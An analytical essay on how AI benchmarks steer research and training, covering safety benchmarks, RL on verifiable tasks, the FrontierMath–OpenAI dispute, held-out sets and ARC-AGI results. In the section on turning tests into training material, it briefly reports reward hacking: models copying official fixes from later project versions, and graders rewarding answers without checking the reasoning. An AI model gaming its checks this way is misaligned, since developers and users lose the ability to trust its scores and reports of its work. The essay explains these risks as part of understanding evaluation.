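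None of this shows how companies divide their researchers' time. During 2025 the announcements featured fewer tests of mathematics and coding and more tests of agents. New agent benchmarks may have led developers to work on agents, but it is at least as likely that developers wanted agents they could sell and benchmark makers responded. A researcher would need dated internal plans or staffing records to tell which came first.

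The influence may now run mainly from companies to universities. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks in the announcements, 43.9% had industry jobs and 39.0% were academics. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. An academic who picks a well-known benchmark is therefore increasingly likely to be working on a problem that company researchers defined.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, consider the view that rich laboratories solve the problem of narrow benchmarks because they can ignore leaderboards and pursue unusual ideas. They answer that a handful of companies would then decide which unusual ideas get a chance. That is a good reason to worry about who chooses, but in giving it they grant that public benchmarks constrain the richest developers less than other researchers. These developers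 probably watch the famous benchmarks closely without basing their research plans on any of them, whereas a doctoral student who needs a publication has much less choice.

### Benchmarks for safety

Some people who worry about dangerous AI, including Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, have argued for using this influence to promote safety research. If researchers gather around problems with a clear score, giving safety problems a score should attract more researchers to them. Hendrycks and Woodside's series *Pragmatic AI Safety* proposes that safety research adopt habits that have made the machine-learning community good at solving technical problems. The essay *Race to the Top* calls for starting now to build the capacity to make safety benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, has offered up to $500,000 in prizes for benchmark ideas.

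The argument is that a student can't show progress on a vague aim, such as making models truthful, within the length of a project. A benchmark measures that progress as a number reviewers accept, so the student can build a career on the work without first being persuaded that AI is dangerous. Developers can also use the benchmark to compare their models' truthfulness, and might compete to improve it.

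People who promote safety benchmarks because they attract researchers accept that benchmarks influence what researchers work on. This influence doesn't depend on the subject. If a truthfulness benchmark can lead people to work on truthfulness, a benchmark for breaking into computers can lead people to work on that. It would therefore be inconsistent for them to dismiss the worry that a new capability benchmark will attract researchers too.

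One can consistently treat safety and capabilities benchmarks differently, but this requires an extra premise. Safety is a smaller field with fewer established tests, so a new benchmark might attract many researchers there and almost none in a field that already has dozens. This is plausible for coding or mathematics, where developers have plenty of targets, but much less so for a dangerous ability that nobody has measured yet. Someone can also accept that benchmarks steer research without accepting that they accelerate capabilities, as the example of the ten teams shows.

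The evidence on adoption should lower hopes for the plan. Researchers kept making datasets that their colleagues ignored, so prize money can pay for a benchmark that nobody uses. None of the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 announcements dealt with safety or bias. Developers usually report such results in model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, which Baack and colleagues did not study. But a race to the top requires companies to promote their safety scores, and they did not do so in their announcements.

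Developers also use benchmarks for purposes their makers did not intend. GPQA is a set of science questions that people without expert training cannot answer even by searching the web. Its creators intended it for safety research, to help develop ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the 2025 announcements, developers used its hardest version, GPQA Diamond, to show how capable their models were, and it was the second most popular benchmark. A benchmark intended for safety can also steer people towards capability if a more capable model automatically scores higher. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) raises this concern about many safety benchmarks.

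Lotfi and colleagues worry instead that a safety benchmark could misdirect research. People disagree about what would make an AI system safe or aligned with human values, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is judging. Decades of use have also given researchers some confidence that higher capability scores mean real progress, but nobody has that confidence in safety scores. If a refusal rate (how often a model declines harmful requests) became the accepted measure, researchers could spend years improving it and neglect dangers that it doesn't capture. This is a strong objection to letting one safety benchmark dominate, but a weaker objection to building several and dropping those that fail. Lotfi and colleagues themselves agree that the field needs safety metrics.

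### Locked into one approach

Steering researchers toward a benchmark can also slow progress on it. Suppose an established method scores 70 and gains one point a year. A new method scores 50 but would gain five points a year if as many people worked on it. It would catch up after five years, and after eight it would lead by 90 to 78. If researchers can publish only by beating the best score, few will work on the new method during those five years, and it will never make those gains, though the leaderboard will still show steady progress from the established method.

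The gap tends to widen in practice. Lotfi and colleagues point out that an established method comes with years of tuned settings, shared software and suitable hardware, and that researchers have to recreate much of this for a new method before they can compare the two fairly. They call the resulting loss an "exaptation tax". In biology, exaptation happens when a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes useful for another, as jaw bones in the ancestors of mammals became part of the ear. An idea can be reused this way only if someone keeps working on it while it looks uncompetitive.

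Lotfi and colleagues take their main examples from the history of neural networks. In the late 1990s, support vector machines, a simpler way to classify data, did better on benchmarks, and many researchers moved to them. In machine translation, a neural approach existed by 1997, but methods based on counting phrases dominated until about 2014. Benchmarks can't explain that whole delay, because neural translation needed faster chips and more data than anyone had in 1997. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks did not prevent neural translation and eventually showed its value.

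In another of their cases, though, a leading conference accepted a new idea without a winning score. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another tries to spot them, explicitly did not claim to beat existing methods. A reviewer wondered whether the paper was strong enough, but it was accepted and became one of the most cited in the field.

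Lotfi and colleagues know about the ideas on their list because every one eventually succeeded, and they concede that nobody can observe the innovations a field never pursued. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite research showing that the range of topics in AI has stopped growing, though they accept that computing costs and agreement on methods that work may be partly responsible. Campolo (2025) adds in *State-of-the-Art* that benchmarking works best when researchers accept one test and put their theoretical disputes aside. Researchers then cannot use the scores to judge whether they chose the right test, because that was one of the disputes.

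The lack of a standard benchmark also causes problems. Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, has no agreed test. Dehghani and colleagues report that teams choose data and scoring rules that suit their own methods, and that the ranking of some methods changes with the scoring rule. They think this slows progress while giving an illusion of it. Benchmarks such as DARPA's speech contests and ImageNet have also restarted progress in fields that had stalled.

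Whether a benchmark helps a new method seems to depend mostly on how far behind the method starts. AlexNet won the first time its makers entered it, so the contest helped it at once. A method that needs five more years of work gets no such help, and neural networks were good enough to win in 2012 only because people such as LeCun and Hinton had kept working on them. Lotfi and colleagues would like conferences to accept some papers for their new ideas and others for their scores, and to protect unproven lines of work for a limited time. That would slow some of the work on today's leading methods, and nobody can say in advance whether the protected ideas would be worth the delay.

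## How does a hard test become training material?

Leaderboards and conference reviewers influence what people work on, but a company can also use a benchmark more directly, by training a model on tasks of the same kind. The usual method is to reward attempts that pass an automatic check, using reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for an Epoch AI newsletter. They trace the current wave of this training to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that learned from mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers.

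### One problem, eight attempts

Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. There are 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of 15. Adding the first two totals counts those 66 twice, and they shouldn't be counted at all, so the answer is 333 + 200 − 2 × 66 = 401. An easy mistake is to subtract the 66 only once, which gives 467.

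A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can write eight different solutions to the same problem. Suppose two end in 401, five in 467 and one in 533. The grader, a few lines of code, awards 1 to solutions that end in the correct answer, 401, and 0 to the rest, without checking the reasoning.

One common training method, called GRPO, then compares the attempts with each other. It gives each attempt the value

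A = (r − r̄) / s,

where r is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward of the group and s is the standard deviation. Here r̄ is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make every step of the two correct solutions more likely and every step of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these values. The next time the model has to count things in overlapping lists, it is slightly more likely to subtract the overlap twice. Developers repeat this over a great many problems.

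If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every A is zero, and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, eight attempts have only a 15% chance of including a correct one, while 64 have a 73% chance. One person suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

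A very hard test is poor training material when it is new. It becomes useful when models start to solve some of it, and stops being useful well before saturation. Training on easier tasks first can make it useful sooner, because a model may then begin to solve problems it had always failed.

Grading without checking the reasoning is also a weakness, because a solution that reaches 401 through two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound one. In coding tasks, models have found the official fix in a later version of the same project and copied it. Developers call this reward hacking, and the interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality of a training task. A faulty grader does more damage in training than in measurement. A developer that trained on tasks like the broken ones in SWE-Bench Pro would reward incomplete programs and discourage correct ones.

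### Four uses of a benchmark

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks AI will master, argues that anyone who can check solutions to a task can build a training environment for it. If so, any automatically scored benchmark could become training material. In practice a developer can train on the benchmark's questions, train on similar ones, use the score to choose between training runs, or only report the score.

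Training on the questions themselves mostly raises the score. A model that has seen the counting problem often enough can answer 401 from memory and still fail when the limit changes from 1,000 to 2,000. It may also learn a usable method, especially if it had to find the solution by trial and error, but its score on those questions no longer shows whether it did.

Training on similar questions is harder to judge. A programmer could generate thousands of versions of the counting problem, each with its answer, by changing the limit and the two divisors. A model trained only on these might learn a formula for two divisors and nothing else. If the problems also involved card hands, routes through a grid and overlapping groups of people, the model would be more likely to learn general methods of counting.

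Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that he lost trust in benchmarks that year because teams at AI companies inevitably build training environments that closely resemble the benchmarks they care about. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's builders, gave a similar account in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He suspects that researchers want good scores on release day and take inspiration from the tests when they design training tasks, perhaps without meaning to. He compares the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but will probably have a worse career than one who did well after 100 hours. This could explain why a model that passes difficult coding tests may introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, and then bring back the first.

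Sutskever was speaking partly from hearsay, and neither man offers measurements. In a passage that Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog, Karpathy says that models trained this way also learned to break problems into intermediate steps, and that most of the capability progress of 2025 came from longer training of this kind on models of about the same size. The two opinions are compatible if training on tasks similar to a benchmark raises ability but raises the score more. How much of the gain carries over to other abilities seems to depend on the subject. One seller of training environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well.

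A developer can also keep the benchmark out of training and use it to decide which experiments worked. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* considers this the main way a good test speeds up AI, because machine-learning research is largely trying many things and keeping what works. If the test tracks a real ability, the developer ends up with a better model.

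When a company uses a test to choose between versions of a model, the score rises by more than the ability does. Suppose it compares 20 versions on 290 questions, and every version has a 25% chance of solving each one. The best of the 20 will score about 30% by luck alone. If the versions differ in ability, the company will probably pick one of the better ones, but its score will usually still include some luck. Outsiders can hardly detect that a company has used the test this way, because the questions never enter the training data.

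If a company tests a finished model once and only reports the score, it changes neither the model's ability nor what the score means. But the prospect of reporting a score gives researchers a reason to train on tasks like those in the test.

### From school problems to a trade in tasks

Two collections from 2021 set the pattern for mathematics. OpenAI's GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and MATH, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 12,500 problems from school competitions. Each includes about 7,500 problems, similar to those in the test, for developers to train on. Nearly all the answers are short enough for a program to check, which later made such problems convenient for reinforcement learning.

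Coding tests added a setting in which the model can act. A task in the style of SWE-bench Verified consists of a real software project as it stood before somebody fixed a bug, and tests that fail until the bug is gone. The model can read files, edit them and run the program. Developers call this setting and its available actions an environment. The same package of project, instructions and tests can measure a model or train it. An employee of one environment company estimated that customers ask for training 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. Some developers, particularly those behind the leaders, instead collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate them.

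Suppliers now build imitations of ordinary office software and websites. Barber and Denain describe a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates, and a copy of Excel in which it must summarise revenue by region. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a convincing copy of Slack costs around $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

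In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By the time of the 2026 ICML conference, leading companies were budgeting billions, according to *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a talk by Zhan, an investor. They still spend much more on computing power. OpenAI's projected research computing bill for 2026, for example, was about $19 billion.

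Some of these products are based directly on benchmarks. The company Prime Intellect has offered to pay people to build environments, including ones based on prominent benchmarks. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best people to build environments are probably those who make benchmarks that others use. Public coding tests therefore seem to have provided both a format for the environments and some of the skill needed to build them.

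It is unclear whether AI companies still need public benchmarks as a source of training material. Coding environments have moved from fixing one bug to working across the several programs a software engineer uses in a day. One founder expected office work to grow fastest because AI companies look for tasks that are valuable and easy to score. A company that wants to sell a model to accountants can order accounting tasks even if no one has published an accounting benchmark. Most of Barber and Denain's sources make or buy environments and spoke anonymously, so they are more reliable on prices and practices than on future demand. But if they are right about how easily companies can order tasks, a new public benchmark adds less training material than it would have in 2021.

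### FrontierMath and its sponsor

The dispute over FrontierMath shows how these uses can overlap. Epoch AI announced this collection of original mathematics problems in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that the model submits its answer as a short program and that a computer can check the output, which is often a whole number. Each problem could therefore go directly into the training loop. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* puts their pay at around $300 to $1,000.

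After the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, Epoch AI approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the problems and could see the questions and solutions, except for a planned held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

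Epoch AI also needed permission to name its sponsor. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. That day Epoch AI posted a fifth version of its FrontierMath paper with one new sentence thanking OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that, according to a LessWrong post, the mathematicians still did not know what OpenAI's role was. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their problems.

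A LessWrong user called meemi made the matter public in a January 2025 post. Meemi complained that contributors should have been able to consider, before they agreed to take part, whether their work might help make AI more capable. Some contributors worried about the dangers of AI, and meemi was sure that some would have refused to work for an AI company. Others might have asked for more money, since people often accept less from a non-profit.

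Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, above all with the mathematicians. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI later acknowledged that, although its contract had kept it from naming OpenAI, it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and had told only some of them.

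Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said that his team was still developing the held-out set, which Besiroglu had described as if it already existed. Glazer said the team could not yet vouch for the 25% figure, though he personally believed that OpenAI had reported it honestly. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*). He called on OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly.

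The verbal agreement covered training, which left open whether OpenAI could use FrontierMath to choose between versions of a model. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* suggests that a developer could also use the benchmark to test a second model trained to judge the steps of a solution, since difficult problems with full solutions are excellent for this. Nat McAleese of OpenAI made a much broader denial, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

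Outsiders cannot check this, but the dates support it. Work on the problems began only around September 2024, which left little time before o3 appeared in December. Meemi, who had passed on a rumour that OpenAI used the problems for validation, conceded that the rumour was wrong if McAleese was telling the truth, but still expected OpenAI to use them for later models. McAleese had called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks "incredibly valuable", and meemi could think of no great value they would have to a developer apart from marketing and guiding development.

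Not every contributor felt deceived. One mathematician commented that the project obviously had an industry sponsor and that OpenAI was the natural guess. This person had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and later thought that staying had been right. Rute (2025), writing on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, agreed that Epoch AI had made a huge mistake but found the reaction too harsh. He pointed out that until recently most benchmarks were public and any company could train on them.

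Contributors could reasonably object to the secrecy even if their work made no difference to the pace of AI, and it probably made little. Another commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* argued that without Epoch AI, OpenAI would have hired mathematicians itself and lost a bit of time. The prices support this, since 300 problems at $300 to $1,000 each would have cost $90,000 to $300,000 in fees, and the price per problem is within the range that Barber and Denain report for ordinary training tasks.

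Google's results support the same conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro solved 38% of the main set and 19% of Tier 4, a later addition of 50 harder problems, although Google had no access to the private problems. The 19% was tied for the highest Tier 4 score until OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%.

### What a held-out set can catch

OpenAI has the questions for all 290 private problems in the main set, known as Tiers 1–3, but Epoch AI eventually withheld the solutions to 53 of them. For Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld both questions and solutions for 20 of the 48 private problems. If a model had memorised solutions that OpenAI could see, it should do worse on the problems whose solutions were withheld. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give this comparison for two of OpenAI's models.

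| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solution | Solved where Epoch AI held it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI had never received. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that five of them were held out. Memorised solutions cannot explain that pattern. On Tiers 1–3, the models did better on the problems OpenAI had received, but Epoch AI found the difference too small to be statistically significant.

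These comparisons could easily miss a moderate leak. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 points, so only a gap of roughly 15 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. The Tier 4 results also suggest that the held-out problems there may be easier, which could hide an advantage on the problems that weren't held out. Testing models from companies that had no access on the same two groups of problems would help, since their scores should reflect the difference in difficulty without any leak.

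In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of all FrontierMath problems because of errors, including some in the answer key, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The percentages in the table predate these changes.

Later results make memorisation an even less likely explanation. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark data, lists an Epoch AI run from September 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved every private problem in the corrected Tier 4. OpenAI had access to only some of these problems, so the model must have solved others that the company had never been given.

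Testing on a held-out set also can't explain every suspicious gap between scores. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that OpenAI reported 32% for its o3-mini model while Epoch AI reported 11%. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing time, or tested it on a different selection of problems. Any of these could produce a large gap even if no answers leaked.

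A developer can train on similar problems even when the solutions are hidden. Epoch AI has published twelve examples and a general description of the subjects, so a mathematician could work out what kind of problem to write. OpenAI could also have paid someone to solve the 53 problems for which it had only the questions. If it trained on similar problems, its models could do equally well on those 53 and on the problems whose solutions it had. The result would then reflect a real ability to solve problems of that type, but would be weak evidence of ability in other mathematics.

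Keeping a test secret also doesn't stop a developer from using its scores to choose between versions of a model, if the developer can get scores often enough. OpenAI can run the problems it owns as many times as it likes, whereas a held-out set that Epoch AI uses only on finished models gives a company a few results a year, too few to guide daily experiments. Limiting how often models are tested therefore matters as much as hiding the answers.

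Even the questions are hard to hide completely. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, Epoch AI has to send the questions there and rely on the company not to collect them. For data security, it tested one DeepSeek model on another firm's servers, which was possible because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets others run its models. SWE-Bench Pro has a similar safeguard for code. Tessl, which makes tools for AI programmers, describes the benchmark's 1,865 tasks as a mixture of public, held-out and commercial projects, and much of the commercial code would never have been on the open web.

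Epoch AI's newer mathematics benchmarks use problems that nobody has solved, so there are no solutions to hide. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Systems must prove or disprove them in Lean, within a fixed budget. Another collection, described in *About FrontierMath*, includes only unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can verify.

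A model cannot memorise the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. But a developer with a checker for such problems could use it to reward a model's attempts without an answer key. At first almost every attempt would fail, so the model would learn little from these problems until it was close to solving them.

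## Does fast improvement on a benchmark show that the benchmark caused it?

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how well a system copes with problems it could not prepare for. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Every puzzle has its own rule. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, but OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% that May.

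ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to discover both by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. A model gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as people playing for the first time.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
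| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the 2026 figures appear in ARC Prize's *Results*, a score table from the foundation that runs the tests. Scores also rose quickly on the Remote Labor Index, a much more practical test that measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

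Rising scores on ARC Prize's benchmarks don't show that the benchmarks caused the improvement, because scores would also have risen if models had improved at everything for other reasons. The benchmarks may still have contributed, since ARC Prize pays people to beat them. It also writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the series creates a "feedback loop" between research questions and advances in AI.

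### Three explanations

A benchmark score can rise because developers worked on the skill it measures (directed effort), because models got better at almost everything (general progress), or because developers found ways to raise the score without improving the skill (score inflation). These explanations predict different results on tests that nobody was targeting.

Suppose models score 20% on a popular puzzle test and 80% a year later. A researcher has kept two other tests secret. One measures the same skill with new puzzles in a new format, and the other measures an unrelated skill, such as summarising legal documents. Models scored 20% on both at the start of the year.

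| Explanation | Popular test | Secret test of the same skill | Secret test of an unrelated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed effort | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| General progress | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Score inflation | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| A mixture | 80% | 60% | 35% |

The mixture is the most realistic case. If the three tests are equally hard, 15 of the 60 points come from general progress, 25 from directed effort and 20 from score inflation.

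Even this result would not show how much the popular test caused. Developers might have worked on puzzles because customers wanted the skill, in which case the 25 points would have come without the benchmark. The benchmark might also have caused some of the general progress. If somebody trying to solve the puzzles invents a better way to train models, scores on legal documents will rise too, much as AlexNet's success on ImageNet helped neural networks in other fields.

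### Who was aiming at ARC-AGI?

ARC-AGI attracted work. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, and paper submissions rose from 47 to 90. The best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. A year later, the best score was 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Nobody would have built these entries without the contest, so directed effort is the obvious explanation for their scores. Some of them can do little besides the benchmark's tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 prize for best paper, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, but it has only 7 million parameters, about a ninth as many as AlexNet, and no one would take its score as a sign of general ability.

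It is less clear that the contest sped up progress in the leading commercial models. ARC Prize reports that the best of them scored 37.6% in December 2025, well above that year's contest winner, though the contest entries ran on much smaller budgets and faced a different set of puzzles. Chollet and colleagues see the same method in both groups, a "refinement loop" in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the example grids and uses the result to improve its next attempt. They find similar behaviour in the written reasoning of commercial models, but they don't show that the companies learned it from the contest.

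Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did pay attention to ARC-AGI, and all reported scores on it in the documents that accompanied their models in 2025. Chollet and colleagues also warn of a new form of contamination, in which a model may still have learned a great deal about puzzles of this kind even though the ones behind the official scores are private.

ARC-AGI-3 can serve as a rough substitute for the secret test of the same skill, because it also requires a model to work out unfamiliar rules. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's games. In November, a much smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. These gaps suggest that much of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 was specific to its puzzles. But the games are also harder because they require exploration and planning, so a model with modest general ability could do well on the puzzles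 and still fail the games.

The order of the models is more informative, because a harder test would not by itself change it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse than GPT-5.6 on the puzzles, at 83.9%, but better on the games, at 72.4%. This counts against the idea that a single general ability determines both scores. However, Sonnet 5.5 came out in late September, six months after the launch of ARC-AGI-3, so Anthropic had more time to practise on similar games. The two models may also have played under different conditions, which affect scores a great deal.

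### The same model with different software

A model plays a game through a harness, the software that shows it the screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with it. OpenAI's own system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With an adapter that used these features, the same model scored 99.9% and cost less to run.

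Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored two months earlier on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different tests, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. The rise on the standard harness was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

In July, before Astra appeared, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported a gain from better software. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one setting kept the model's reasoning between steps, whereas the official harness discarded it after every action. The other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same setup for every model, without any company's special features.

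An outside team went much further. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan moves. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.33% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it. The team reran games on which the model did badly and kept the better result, and ARC Prize has not verified the score, but choosing the better of two runs could hardly account for a gain of 82 points.

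Much of the ability needed for these games probably existed before the official scores reflected it. When new software makes a score jump, the date of the jump is a poor guide to when the model became capable, and therefore to how much the benchmark sped up progress. But Zeng and colleagues built their harness for this benchmark, so the benchmark did cause them to discover what GPT-5.6 could do.

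Whether such discoveries help with other work depends on how specialised the software is. The company Poetiq used a refinement harness to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at almost forty times the cost per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that when an observer objected that the approach might not transfer to practical work, Poetiq answered that its ARC-AGI solver was specialised but the system behind it was meant for general use. Results on practical tasks would be better evidence of that than the company's description.

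Score inflation seems unlikely to explain most of GPT-6 Astra's result. The model played games that ARC Prize had not published, and in its notes it turned each one into a short list of objects, rules and planned moves. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

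### One scale for many tests

Percentages are a poor way to compare progress on different tests. A gain from 1% to 8% looks small beside one from 40% to 70%, but it might take just as much improvement in the model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

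C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method became the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date.

GPT-4 is rated 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is rated 2.65. On a hypothetical new benchmark with a difficulty of 3.5 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts that GPT-4 would score 0.3% and GPT-5 would score 7%. A model rated another 1.05 above GPT-5 would score 65%. Capability grows by the same amount in both steps, but anyone watching only the scores would see years of failure and then a sudden jump.

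The same reasoning applies to ARC-AGI-3. The best verified score was 0.51% at the launch in March, 7.8% in July and 62.7% on the standard harness in September. Taking ln(score/(1 − score)) undoes the S-shaped curve and gives −5.3, −2.5 and 0.5. On this scale, the 7-point rise between March and July was almost as large as the 55-point rise between July and September. The conversion is rough, because ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency and not just success, but it makes the second jump look much less exceptional. Progress was still about twice as fast after July, because the second period was only half as long.

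OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 100% on ExploitBench, which suggest general progress. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, the model scored 72.6%, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the log-odds scale, which removes the S-curve, that is a gain of 0.3, compared with 3.0 on ARC-AGI-3. Either ARC-AGI-3 scores rise about nine times as steeply with general ability, perhaps because one missing skill had been blocking most of the games, or Astra improved far more at games than at office software. Two models are too few to tell which. Astra also took about half as long on each computer task, which the score doesn't measure.

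Ho and colleagues summarise each model's general ability as a single number, which accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Much of that variation is between old and new models, since newer models do better on nearly everything. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies were optimising for different things.

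Epoch AI acknowledges that the index also has a weakness common to benchmarks. If developers optimised their models for most of the 38 tests at once without making them more capable overall, the index would still show general progress.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. In Ho and colleagues' version, the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Benchmarks might produce a speedup like this if they accelerate the abilities they measure.

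The statistical evidence for that date is not strong. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with no speed-up, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. The date is also slightly early for the cause Epoch AI considers likely, which is reasoning models, models that work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, only in September.

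A later analysis makes the speed-up itself more convincing. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. On three of the four measures (the general index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The general index and the mathematics score share some tests, so the three results are not independent, but together they are much better evidence than one break in one series.

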